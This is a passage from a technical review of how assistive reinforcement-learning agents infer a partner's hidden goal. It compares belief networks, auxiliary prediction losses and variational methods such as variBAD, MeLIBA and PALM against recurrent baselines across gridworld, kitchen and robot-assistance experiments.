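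Designers can instead feed the prediction into the policy. The policy then doesn't have to find the goal among its hidden units, and designers can overwrite the prediction to see whether the action changes. *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tried both arrangements for predicting another agent's behaviour. But the prediction can leave out information the policy needs. If the head passes on only the most likely colour, the policy can't tell a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.47, and in the three-colour game it should collect in the first case and wait in the second.

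Training the belief network separately from the policy prevents the reward signal from making its goal predictions less accurate. The network has its own memory, learns only from the goal labels, and passes its output or the activations of an inner layer to the policy. But its training doesn't teach it which details of the goal matter for helping.

None of these arrangements removes the noise that uncertainty about the goal adds to the reward.

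κ matters most for a shared head, because two losses then pull on the same weights. If κ is too small, the noisy reward signal dominates, and if it is too large, the shared layers serve prediction at the expense of action. *ColorGrid* uses 0.2 and reports lower scores with 0.4. There is no standard value, since the right one depends on the scale of the rewards and the form of the loss. Humplik and colleagues used a weight of 10 for a shared head in a bandit game. With a separate belief network, they had no balance to tune.

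*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) shows that a network's structure can affect its accuracy even when the training labels are the same. Its networks watch a simulated agent and predict its goal, with labels for the agent's desires and beliefs available in training. One network uses the labels only as an extra loss, while the other has to predict the goal from its predictions of the desires and beliefs. In one test, the network with the extra loss was right 43.6% of the time and the other 51.9%. With agents they hadn't seen in training, the figures were 44.9% and 55.9%. In most tests, the network with the extra loss still did better than one trained without the labels. These networks predict goals but don't help anyone, so the results don't show whether a policy would use the predictions well.

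### A separate network against a shared head

Humplik and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained a plain recurrent agent (essentially RL²), the same agent with shared heads, and an agent with a separate belief network. The policy and critic received the output of the belief network's second-to-last layer, and the reward signal did not update the belief network's weights. In early trials, giving the policy a random sample from the belief instead worked worse.

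| Task | What the agent has to find out | What tells it |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | how often each of 20 arms pays, in 100 pulls | payoffs |
| Semicircle | where on a semicircle the target is | +1 on reaching it |
| Cheetah | the speed at which to run | more reward near the right speed |
| Noisy target | a point in a square | random rewards, likelier near the point |
| Numpad | the order in which to roll over tiles in a 3 × 3 grid | +1 for each longer correct start, and lights |

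Humplik and colleagues ran the semicircle task with a simple point, a rolling ball and a four-legged robot. The agent with the belief network beat the plain recurrent agent on the cheetah, the noisy target, and the ball and four-legged versions of the semicircle. It also beat the agent with shared heads on the bandit, the simple-point semicircle and Numpad. Numpad is the hardest task because the agent has to remember events from more than 100 steps earlier and there are 704 possible sequences. The harder experiments were repeated only three times each.

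The belief network did not help PPO on the simple semicircle task, which Humplik and colleagues attribute to a lack of stored games. It did help when they trained the same agent with SVG(0), an algorithm that reuses old games. In the bandit task, fresh games were enough for the belief network to help. An assistant trained with PPO could store its old games and use them to train only the belief network.

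The choice of label mattered too. On Numpad, predicting the sequence itself worked best. Predicting an expert's next action, the training task's ID number or a learned code for the task also helped, but expert actions and learned codes led to more overfitting to the training tasks. When the assistant helps a person, the equivalent of the best label is a description of the goal, such as the house plan, rather than an arbitrary number for each house.

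Humplik and colleagues also compared their agent with PEARL, which infers the task too but explores by Thompson sampling: it draws one possible task at random from its belief and acts for a while as if that task were the true one. On a semicircle task, the agent with the belief network found the target much faster because it swept past as many untried places as it could on each trip, while PEARL went to a single guess. Suppose the target is in one of ten places and a sweep passes five of them. Sweeping then takes 1.5 trips on average, while checking one new place per trip takes 5.5. A good belief therefore helps an assistant much less if the assistant commits to one guess at a time.

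In all these tasks, the agent learns from its own rewards. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to assistance. Its agent cooks with an unfamiliar partner and sees only the 7 × 7 cells around itself. A separate recurrent network learns from labels to predict where the partner is and what it will do next. PPO trains the policy but can't alter this network. The policy receives the network's belief and a measure of its uncertainty through a connection that starts at zero, so training begins from the plain recurrent policy.

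| Average score with 12 unfamiliar partners | Usual simulated training partners | More varied simulated training partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent policy | 163.3 | 181.6 |
| With belief network | 183.1 | 249.0 |

With the usual training partners, the belief network raises the score by 20 points, but this gain is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 10. With more varied partners, the gain is a clear 67 points. A belief about a partner's behaviour is probably more useful if the network has trained on many kinds of behaviour.

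Yang and colleagues also tested whether the policy uses the belief by replacing the belief message with zeros in the trained agent and changing nothing else. The agent's choices changed little while the partner was in view and most in the period after the partner had left view. The score fell furthest with partners who spent the most time out of sight. The belief concerns a partner's position and habits, not its goal, but the same test would work for an assistant's goal belief. In games with 66 people, the agent scored higher than two earlier methods, and people most often ranked it first. That comparison tests the whole system, including the more varied training partners, rather than the belief alone.

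An inaccurate belief can still be useful. In a foraging game with a limited view, the belief model in *ROTATE* (2025) placed hidden food correctly about 42% of the time and the hidden teammate about 36%, compared with 9% for random guessing. Agents that used it scored 0.89, while recurrent policies scored 0.75. Part of the gain may come from the training method, which swaps agents mid-game. One recurrent network can't use another's hidden state, a problem that a shared belief model avoids.

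### A goal loss for agents that already see the goal

In the full ColorGrid game, blocks of three colours fill a tenth of a 32 × 32 grid. Both players score +1 when either collects a block of the goal colour, and −1 when either collects any other block. A new block then appears elsewhere. The goal colour changes at random about once every 48 steps. One player, the leader, stands in for the human and always sees the goal colour, while the other, the follower, is the assistant.

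The experiment with the goal-prediction loss also varied how the penalty for wrong blocks was introduced. In some runs the full penalty applied from the start, while in others it was zero at first and rose to its full size between 4 and 10 million steps, out of 80 million. The table gives the two players' total reward over 128 steps, averaged over three runs.

| | Penalty phased in | Full penalty from the start |
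|---|---|---|
| With goal-prediction loss | 48.8 | −0.7 |
| Without | 32.8 | −1.0 |

Phasing in the penalty made the larger difference. The loss added 16 points on top of it, and almost nothing without it.

In all of these runs, both players saw the goal colour as an input. The head only had to repeat what the network had just received, so the 16 points can't come from better inference. The network also had no memory, because *ColorGrid* adds an LSTM only when the follower has to infer the goal. The loss instead improved learning. *ColorGrid* explains that predicting the colour forces the shared layers to carry it through to the policy, which can then use it when reward is rare. With half as many blocks, agents without the loss stopped collecting as soon as the penalty began to rise, while agents with the loss recovered and learned to collect the right colour.

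### The pull toward doing nothing

As in the three-colour game, collecting a random block at the full penalty has an expected reward of −⅓, so agents learn to avoid blocks before they can learn which ones to collect. Phasing in the penalty lowers the break-even point early in training. If the penalty for a wrong block is c, collecting has a positive expected reward when the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). That threshold starts at zero and reaches ⅓, the success rate of random picking, when c is ½, 7 million steps into training. It settles at ½ after 10 million steps. Agents that see the goal colour only have to learn to match it to the blocks by then. A follower that doesn't see it also has to learn to infer it from the leader's behaviour.

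*ColorGrid* trained such a follower alongside a leader with a fixed policy. A block of the goal colour earned 1, 2 or 4 points, depending on the run, and any other block lost 1, so a random block was worth −⅓, 0 or +⅔ points on average. The follower collected blocks of every colour when the average was +⅔ and none when it was −⅓. It learned to favour the goal colour only when the average was 0, and even then it still collected wrong blocks.

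All three followers scored well below a simple copying rule, which heads for the nearest block of whatever colour the leader collected last. A recurrent network could easily learn this rule, since it only requires remembering one colour. Goal blocks fill about one cell in thirty, so after the goal changes, the leader usually reaches a new goal block within a few steps, and the rule is then correct again. Changing how often the goal switches also made no significant difference to the reward, even when it never switched. The followers probably did badly because they had trouble starting to learn, not because the goal was hard to infer.

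These followers had neither the goal-prediction loss nor a phased-in penalty, and each result comes from a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show how the loss would affect inference. The nearest test is a run in which the designers also penalised the players for staying close together. That run probably included the loss, which was part of the default settings. The follower explored while wrong blocks carried no penalty, then stopped collecting once the penalty began to rise. A follower scored better when it started from a network first trained with the goal in view than when it started from scratch.

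The same trap appears when an agent can learn from experts. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that has to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order while experts do the same nearby. The first tile it visits always gives +1, as does each later tile in the right order, and a wrong tile gives −1.5. A guess at the second tile is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. Plain recurrent PPO agents stopped after the first tile in every run, even with experts to watch.

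Ndousse and colleagues explain why watching doesn't help such an agent. Policy-gradient training adjusts each action's probability in proportion to the reward that follows:

∇J = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Rₜ

Suppose an expert opens a door that the agent has never managed to open. If the agent earns nothing in that game, every return Rₜ is zero and the demonstration doesn't change the network. An assistant shares the human's reward, so its reward isn't exactly zero when it idles. But that reward comes from the human's work, so the assistant learns nothing from it about actions it never tries.

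The remedy was a loss for predicting the next image of the grid. It uses no goal labels, but predicting the image requires predicting what the expert will do. An expert's surprising move therefore changes the network even when no reward follows. Most runs with this loss scored higher than the experts, because the agents let an expert make the mistakes that lowered the score and then followed. Other runs failed completely. A loss for reproducing the current image, which doesn't require predicting anyone's moves, helped less. Agents that had the prediction loss but no experts to watch did as badly as the plain agents, so the loss worked by letting agents use the experts' behaviour.

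When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty, the agents no longer learned to rely on the experts, because they could find the order by trial and error without being penalized. Similarly, an assistant gains nothing by inferring the person's goal before acting if its mistakes aren't penalized. But a large penalty at the start of training teaches it not to act.

### Goal features in a simulated kitchen

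*Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant in realistic simulated kitchens. The main agent makes breakfast, tidies up or makes coffee, and has one limitation, such as being unable to lift heavy objects or open things. The assistant cannot see the main agent's current goal or limitation.

Cao and colleagues first trained a network to infer both from about 60,000 short recordings, each with five moments from a task. They then froze this network and used PPO to train an LSTM policy that took the network's internal features as input. They tested the policy in new kitchens, on tasks the main agent could not finish alone.

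| Helper | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.4% |
| End-to-end | 26.7% |
| Search with the predicted goal | 27.4% |
| Policy with goal features | 37.4% |
| Policy with goal and limitation features | 41.9% |
| Same, with further training (full method) | 48.3% |
| Search with the true goal | 59.3% |

The step from 26.7% to 41.9% is weaker evidence for explicit goal inference than it looks, because the two helpers differ in several other ways. Cao and colleagues describe the end-to-end helper as a feed-forward network and mention no memory. It sees the main agent's latest action but apparently nothing earlier, while the other helper has the five-moment window and an LSTM. The end-to-end helper also trained for 350 epochs, until it stopped improving, against 840 for the other, and had no recordings to learn from beforehand. So the comparison doesn't show how well an end-to-end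 recurrent policy would perform. The gain from 37.4% to 41.9% is better evidence, because those two helpers differ only in the limitation features.

The search succeeds more than twice as often when it is given the true goal as when it acts on the network's single best guess, using the same hand-written rules in both cases. The network names the goal correctly 83.6% of the time, but more than a third of the recordings have the label "none" because the helper never saw the main agent. If those recordings were as common in the accuracy test and the network got them all right, its accuracy on the rest would be about 75%. The policy that receives the network's internal features does much better than the search that receives only the best guess. The policy also had far more training, so the gap isn't due to the features alone.

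To discourage their helper from doing what people can do for themselves, Cao and colleagues penalized unnecessary help by 30 points and rewarded completing a goal with 20. When the penalty applied from the start of training, the end-to-end helper completed 6.7% of tasks, no better than random actions, and the helper with goal and limitation features completed 18.1%. When they added the penalty only after 840 epochs of training without it, the helper with these features completed 48.3% and gave less unnecessary help than a version that never had the penalty. As in ColorGrid, information about the goal reduced the effect of an early penalty but didn't eliminate it.

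### When a head is worth adding

Allchin's hidden-state tasks give the clearest measure of when a shared head helps. On the counting tasks, where the final number has to be divisible by k, Allchin trained recurrent PPO with and without a loss for predicting the true hidden state. The table shows each version's success rate as a share of the best possible rate.

| k | PPO alone | Gain from predicting the state |
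|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

The prediction head makes a large difference when PPO doesn't learn the state without it, but almost none otherwise. With the head, the agent gets close to the best possible rate at every k up to 9. The head helps less when the network already has the right information but still chooses badly, as happened on another of Allchin's tasks.

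An agent in these tasks has to choose a digit on every turn, and random choices already earn about half of the best rate when k is 3, so better knowledge of the state quickly increases its reward. A Minecraft assistant, however, can stand still, and its early blocks lose points on average. This may be why the goal-prediction loss did not help PPO in the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues.

Successful training runs often made acting worthwhile before the agent was good at inference. ColorGrid phased in its penalty, and Cao and colleagues began with a period in which all help was welcome. On Numpad, Humplik and colleagues showed the agent a random part of the hidden sequence during training, so that it could learn to move between tiles before it could work out the order. An assistant's designer could similarly reveal part of the goal in some training games, such as one wall of the house, and then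 reveal less.

Where designers have the resources for a second network, it also helps to give the policy a predictor that reward can't alter. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) found that also training the belief part on reward did not bring it closer to the exact Bayesian solution, though that system learned by prediction without task labels.

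Labels also make the network specialise more in its training games. In the wait-or-guess game, Xiao added a loss that matched the agent's belief to the exact one. The agent decided sooner but overfitted to its training noise levels, and it did worse in noisier games than the version without the loss. Humplik and colleagues reduced a similar problem by adding noise to the belief network's inner layer and penalising it for keeping unneeded information, which narrowed the gap between its accuracy on stored games and on current ones. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), giving an agent its teammates' true actions raised its average score with new teammates from 8.1 to 9.0, but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new layouts.

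## How can an assistant learn a belief without goal labels?

An assistant can learn a belief by learning to predict what it will observe later. A person's next action depends on their goal, so a network that predicts the person's actions well must keep the evidence about that goal, even without goal labels. In small games with artificial partners, agents trained this way have matched or beaten recurrent policies trained on reward alone. In the experiment closest to real assistance, where a robot scratches a simulated patient's itch, the learned belief also did better in most comparisons.

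A simulator provides goal labels automatically, but recordings of real people usually lack them, and the goals of new users are always unlabelled. A network can learn without labels from observed behaviour alone, but what it learns may not correspond to the goal.

### Turning prediction into a belief

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, developed the standard method for a single agent facing an unknown task. They assume that all tasks share the same reward and transition functions and differ only in a short latent vector, m. They don't assign meanings to the vector's numbers in advance, and their experiments use only five.

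The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the history h and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in m. These define a Gaussian distribution q(m | h), which serves as the belief. The decoder takes a sample of m from this distribution, along with the states and actions, and predicts the rewards and next states of the episode.

The aim is to make the recorded episodes as probable as possible under the model. The probability of an episode τ is an average over all possible values of m:

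p(τ) = ∫ p(m) p(τ | m) dm

This integral is too hard to compute. But multiplying and dividing by q(m | h) turns it into an average under the encoder's distribution, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. This gives a lower bound that training can raise:

log p(τ) ≥ E_q[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | h) ‖ p(m) )

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder can predict the episode well from values of m drawn from the belief. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the belief differs from the prior p(m).

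The three-colour game shows how the two terms work together. Suppose m names a colour, and the decoder has to predict only the one step the assistant has seen, which was toward red.

| Belief in red, blue, green | Reconstruction | Divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.64 | 0.46 | −1.10 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −0.22 | 1.10 | −1.32 |

The exact Bayesian belief, in the middle row, scores highest. Its score is the logarithm of one third, the true probability that the human's first step goes toward red. An undecided belief explains the step poorly, while a certain belief explains it best but diverges from the prior more than one step can justify.

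In variBAD, the decoder predicts the rest of the episode as well as the past, which is possible because training uses complete recordings. The encoder therefore learns what the evidence implies about places the agent hasn't visited yet. The first prior is a standard Gaussian, and each later prior is the belief from the step before, so the divergence term discourages large changes in the belief from one step to the next.

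These changes can make the distribution more confident than the exact belief, which matters if anyone wants to read it as a probability. If the decoder in the example also had to predict the human's next step, the best weight on red would be 0.92 instead of 0.80, because red is the colour that best predicts the future on average. Using the previous belief as the prior also favours confidence, because the decoder scores past steps that the prior already reflects. Zintgraf and colleagues gave the divergence only a tenth of its weight in their experiments with simulated robots. At that weight, certainty about red would score −0.33 in the table, higher than the exact belief's −0.69.

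Training can compensate because the meaning of m is not fixed in advance. Some values of m can come to represent "probably red", and the decoder can then spread its predictions over the colours. But the width of the Gaussian is not a calibrated probability of being wrong.

### Acting on a belief or on a guess

The policy receives the current state together with the mean and standard deviation of m, and learns from reward. Zintgraf and colleagues found it unnecessary to update the encoder with the reward signal. Without that update, there is no need to balance two losses, and the encoder can learn from stored episodes, as with the separate belief network of Humplik and colleagues. The decoder is used only during training. Without the decoder and its loss, variBAD would reduce to RL².

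The policy can use the standard deviation to judge how much to rely on the mean. Suppose one number in m tracks how much salt a cook wants. If the mean is middling and the standard deviation is small, the assistant should add a medium amount of salt. If the mean is the same but the standard deviation is large, the assistant doesn't know yet and should probably wait or ask.

PEARL, by contrast, samples a single task from its belief and acts as if that task were the true one, a shortcut called posterior sampling. In the three-colour game, after seeing one step toward red, such an assistant collects red 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.60, and one of the other colours 20% of the time, for −0.80. It averages 0.32, while always collecting the likeliest colour would average 0.60. At a tie between red and blue, its average reward is about −0.11, although waiting for one more step would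 give an expected reward of 0.65. A single sample never shows that the evidence is balanced, so the policy has no reason to wait.

### variBAD against RL²

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested variBAD in a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each step off the goal and 1 for each step on it, and has four episodes of 15 steps to find the goal and collect reward. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and by the second episode it does as well as an agent that knows the goal. An agent that uses posterior sampling walks to one guessed cell at a time and needs six episodes to do as well, while variBAD did so by the third.

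variBAD found exactly the Bayes-optimal strategy in four of 20 training runs and RL² in none, but both came very close in the others. Their usual mistake was to leave cells for the second episode that didn't all lie on one short path from the start. A larger difference appeared when the test continued for two episodes longer than training had. RL² got worse after the fourth episode, probably because its hidden state of 128 numbers drifted, while variBAD's belief had settled on the goal and stayed there.

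The decoder also lets people see what the agent has inferred. In the grid, its predicted reward for each cell fell to zero as the agent ruled that cell out, and the probability was spread over the remaining cells until the agent found the goal.

The second set of tests had four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which robots had to run in an unknown direction, run at an unknown speed, or walk with an unfamiliar body. Only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL sometimes walked in the wrong direction for two episodes because it had sampled the wrong task. When a two-legged robot had to run forwards or backwards, RL² scored lower than variBAD and learned more slowly and less stably. RL² took about 60 hours to train, compared with 48 for variBAD. Each result comes from five training runs.

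This is modest evidence for the explicit belief. The two methods differ in the decoder, the separate store of old episodes, whether reward trains the memory, and the form of the summary the policy receives. The comparison doesn't show which of these matters. The forwards-or-backwards task has only two possible goals, so the difference in results is very unlikely to come from representing a complicated belief.

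variBAD also needed more simulated experience than PEARL, which reuses old data for its policy as well. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) showed that this is a fixable weakness. It trained variBAD's policy on stored data too and substantially reduced the amount of experience needed.

### Predicting a partner

An assistant can't use variBAD unchanged, because variBAD's encoder reads rewards, which an assistant working with a real person doesn't see. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MeLIBA, which changes what the decoder predicts. MeLIBA learns a belief about another agent by predicting that agent's future actions.

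MeLIBA splits the latent variable in two. A permanent part m describes what kind of partner this is and stays the same all game. A changing part mₜ describes the partner's current state of mind, such as how often it has seen others cooperate. The reconstruction term adds up the log-probabilities of the partner's later actions:

E_q[ Σₖ log p(aₖ | sₖ, m, mₖ) ]

The encoder estimates both parts from the history. The decoder then updates the changing part through the rest of the game, because a partner that reacts to events won't be in the same state of mind ten moves later. The rest follows variBAD. The divergence compares each belief with the previous one, the policy receives the belief's means and spreads, and PPO trains the policy without updating the encoder.

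The first test was the Game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, each gets 1 point. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither swerves, both lose a point. The agent plays 13 rounds against one of three programmed opponents. One swerves only after the agent has swerved once, another after two swerves in a row, and the third after three. An agent that knows which opponent it faces can earn 8 points every second, third or fourth round. An agent that doesn't know has to keep swerving until the opponent does to find out.

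MeLIBA learned this strategy with one number for each part. The permanent number separated the three opponents within a step or two, and the changing number tracked the count of swerves. RL² learned the best strategy just as quickly. The game is short and each opponent follows a simple rule, so a recurrent network can learn to count from reward alone.

Two other agents did worse. A version of MeLIBA with only the permanent part failed because its decoder couldn't represent an opponent that keeps count. LIOM, an earlier method that passes the policy a random sample from the belief, did much worse still. Its decoder had the same limitation, so the gap between the two is good evidence that sampling hurt performance here. Giving LIOM a larger latent variable or letting reward train its encoder helped somewhat, but neither closed the gap.

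### Treasure Hunt and the probe

The second test is closer to assistance. Two agents pick up coloured coins in a 10 × 10 grid and carry them to banks. Picking up a coin earns 0.1, delivering it to the right bank earns 1, and delivering it to the wrong one loses 1. Of the three programmed partners, two each collect a single colour and the third alternates. A partner waits when its preferred colour isn't available. The agent does best by working out the partner's preference and collecting the other colours.

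| Agent | What the policy receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | mean and spread, permanent and changing parts | 10.1 |
| MeLIBA, permanent part only | mean and spread | 10.0 |
| LIOM | one random sample | 10.2 |
| RL² | recurrent hidden state | 7.7 |
| Non-adaptive policy | nothing about the partner | 1.3 |

Each score is an average of three training runs, and the margins of error are small compared with the gap between RL² and the three agents that predict the partner. Prediction helped, but neither of MeLIBA's refinements did. LIOM's random samples did not hurt its score in this game, probably because the partner's preference becomes clear early and samples from a narrow belief are all similar. A policy needs to know the spread of the belief when it has to act while the evidence is still mixed.

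Zintgraf and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the partner's type from each agent's internal state. The probe was accurate on MeLIBA's latent variables. It worked to some extent on RL²'s hidden state, and its predictions there improved as the game went on. RL² had evidently stored some information about the partner without being explicitly trained to, as the agents in Overcooked did with their partners' speeds.

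The interpretation of this result depends on a comparison that the paper reports inconsistently. It first states that RL² did better than the non-adaptive policy, and later that RL² failed to outperform "the feed-forward policy", apparently the same one. From the second statement it concludes that RL² may never have learned to use what it knew about its partner. The scores support the first statement (7.7 for RL² and 1.3 for the non-adaptive policy), which removes the main reason for thinking that RL² ignored the information.

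The non-adaptive policy is also a poor baseline. Its score of 1.3 is worth about one delivered coin in 100 steps, so it had barely learned the game, and RL² may have beaten it for reasons unrelated to the partner. Nobody tested whether changing RL²'s hidden state would change which coins it chose. The probe does show that RL² held less accurate information about its partner than MeLIBA, and RL² also scored lower. These results don't show how much better tuning of RL² would have narrowed either gap.

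### When reward reveals little about the person

Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that predicting a partner helps when reward is only loosely tied to the partner's type. In many single-agent tasks, reward nearly identifies the task. A robot that has to run at an unknown speed gets more reward as it approaches the right speed, so it can use its rewards to find that speed. In Treasure Hunt, the agent gets the same reward for a red coin whether the partner prefers red or blue. The partner's preference affects the score only indirectly, through which coins are left and how long they take to reach. Reward is therefore a weak signal for telling partners apart, while each of the partner's moves is direct evidence.

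Their experiments make this plausible but don't test it. A test would vary how closely reward follows the partner's type within one game. Comparing Chicken with Treasure Hunt can't isolate that effect because the games differ in too many other ways.

In assistance, the human's actions often reveal more about the goal than the reward does. In the Minecraft game, a block that the human places correctly earns +1 whichever house the human has in mind, but its position and material rule out a large share of the possible houses. An action-prediction loss also keeps training the network while the assistant stands still, as a goal label would.

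The main disadvantage of learning a belief by predicting actions, without goal labels, is that the belief is no longer linked to the reward. If an assistant assigns 60% probability to a house plan, a planner can look up the reward for each block under that plan. A point in MeLIBA's latent space has no such reward attached, so the policy has to learn by trial and error what kind of help suits each region. Action prediction also can't distinguish two goals that lead the person to behave identically, but neither can Bayes' rule with goal labels, given the same evidence.

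### A robot for an itch it can't see

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) applies action prediction to an assistance game. Its main task simulates a patient who can move only the right arm and upper chest, and a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. The robot has to scratch an itch on the patient's arm, but only the patient knows where it is. In a simpler task, the robot pushes a person toward a hidden target on a circle, and the person pushes back at a right angle to the target's direction, so the robot has to make contact before it can learn anything.

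The method, PALM, uses an encoder to turn the last four steps into a latent vector of four numbers. A decoder predicts the person's next movement from this vector, and a divergence term keeps the latent vectors close to a standard Gaussian. No loss uses the itch's position. Unlike in variBAD, the policy receives only the vector, without the spread, and the policy's training signal also updates the encoder. The policy trains with PPO and by imitating expert robots that learned alongside the simulated patients. PALM therefore needs no goal labels to learn its belief, but it relies on privileged help to learn its actions.

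He and colleagues compared it with a plain recurrent network and with another variational model that keeps a separate latent variable for each step. They left some targets and itch positions out of training so that some people would be unfamiliar to the assistant. In the table, an oracle scores 1.

| Task | People | PALM | Latent at every step | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden target | familiar | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
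| | unfamiliar | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Itch along a line | familiar | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| | unfamiliar | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | familiar | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| | unfamiliar | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Itch anywhere, more and less active patients | familiar | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| | unfamiliar | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

PALM beat the plain recurrent network in seven of the eight rows. Its clearest gain was with unfamiliar patients whose itch lies along a line, where it scored nearly twice as high. The plain network was slightly ahead with familiar patients in the same task, and the gap for unfamiliar people in the hidden-target task was within the margins of error. The other variational model beat the plain network in four rows and lost in four, so how the network built its latent belief mattered as much as having one.

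He and colleagues also tested latent variables trained to predict reward. With unfamiliar people in the hidden-target task, these did significantly worse than variables trained to predict actions. The targets lie on a circle, so a good latent space should be ring-shaped, and only action prediction produced a ring. They suspect that reward is too ambiguous, because the robot can go wrong in many ways that all give a low reward. After deployment, a real patient provides movements but no reward, so only the action predictor can keep learning. A few training steps on a new person's movements improved PALM's score with unfamiliar people in the hidden-target task.

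An optimiser created these simulated patients by training human and robot policies in turn. He et al. describe the need to generate such a population as PALM's main limitation. Realistic human movement is much harder to produce than a range of itch positions.

### What a small Gaussian leaves out

A Gaussian has a single peak, but beliefs about goals often have several. After one step toward red and one toward blue, the assistant should believe the goal is red or blue and almost rule out green. If red lies at one end of a latent dimension and blue at the other, the best single Gaussian is wide and centred between them, so it gives the most weight to values that correspond to neither.

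The single peak is less of a problem for a policy that reads only the mean and spread than for a planner that draws samples and treats each as a possible goal. The policy receives the mean and spread as a list of ten numbers, and training can use them to encode "red or blue, not green" in any way the decoder can interpret. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers a reward function from demonstrations, found that the true posterior stayed fairly close to Gaussian when the prior was Gaussian. It leaves other families of distribution, for cases where the posterior is clearly not Gaussian, to future work. Goals from a discrete list, such as recipes or folders, are one such case.

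The size of the belief vector is a stricter limit. Ten numbers are enough to represent a belief over three colours, but a small vector cannot represent a belief over all possible Minecraft houses with separate uncertainty about each wall.

A prediction loss also encourages the encoder to store any detail that improves prediction, even if the assistant doesn't need it. A cook's walking pace and preferred hand help predict her next movement, so they compete with the recipe for space in the belief. Training the encoder to increase the assistant's reward might reduce this problem, but variBAD and MeLIBA deliberately avoid doing so. Goal labels can waste space too, but designers can at least choose labels that leave out walking pace.

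Images make the problem worse. In *ContraBAR*, Choshen and Tamar (2023) point out that variBAD reconstructs whole episodes, which takes too much memory when each observation is an image. The decoder must also reproduce irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls, so the encoder can't learn to ignore them. ContraBAR instead trains the network to use the history to pick out the true later observation from among decoys taken from other episodes. Choshen and Tamar prove that a network that does this perfectly, on data covering every possible history, keeps all the information needed to act optimally.

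ContraBAR performed about as well as variBAD on six simulated-robot tasks. On three tasks with images, where variBAD couldn't run, ContraBAR scored slightly below RL² on one and far above it on two. When training included random colour shifts, ContraBAR kept working in new colour schemes.

A network can pass an easy recognition test without learning which task it faces. For example, if a robot's future position follows from its own movements, the network can reject most decoys by position alone. Decoys from other kitchens would be too easy for an assistant in the same way, so useful decoys would show the same kitchen with a cook who wants something else.

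A learned belief also covers only the tasks or partners in its training data. Zintgraf and colleagues warn that in an unfamiliar task the encoder's inference will be wrong and the policy won't know how to interpret it. They trained variBAD on an effectively unlimited supply of tasks, with new ones in every round. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* (2022) starts with a limited set, estimates the distribution the tasks came from, and trains on new tasks drawn from it, with modest but consistent gains. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021) creates extra tasks by blending the beliefs from several real ones and decoding the blend into a new reward function. For an assistant, a blended task might be helping a cook who wants something between soup and stew, which is useful for training only if real cooks want that too.

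### Sorting partners into types

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines a learned latent space with explicit use of Bayes' rule. Its agent, TALENTS, plays a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits. An encoder and decoder first learn from recorded games between artificial agents to predict players' next several actions, much as in MeLIBA. A clustering algorithm then groups the latent vectors into a few types, and PPO trains a policy to cooperate with each type.

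With a new partner, TALENTS doesn't use the encoder. Its designers argue that encoding an unfamiliar player's moves directly gives unreliable results, particularly with people. Instead, the decoder predicts what each type would do, and the agent compares these predictions with the partner's actual move:

w_c ← w_c × p(a | type c)^η

The method then divides each type's weight w_c by the total. If η is 1, this is Bayes' rule. The method therefore resembles the assistant of Fern and colleagues, except that its types are discovered from data rather than listed by a designer.

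After each update, the agent also divides a small share of the total weight equally among the types, to allow for partners who change strategy. In the three-colour game, an assistant using plain Bayes' rule that has seen 20 steps toward red needs 20 steps toward blue before it considers the two colours equally likely. If it redistributes 5% of the weight after every step, two steps toward blue are enough to make blue the more likely. When a new partner replaced the old one halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without redistribution failed to adjust and earned less from then on.

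In games with 119 participants recruited online, TALENTS scored significantly higher than two strong alternatives, one of which also trained with partners from a learned latent space. With artificial partners, it was best in three of the four kitchens, sometimes by a small margin. In the fourth, where the players have separate jobs, a simple agent trained with the same population did better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the belief, because TALENTS also trains with different partners. Its policy receives only the likeliest type, so it can't distinguish a tie between two types from certainty about one.

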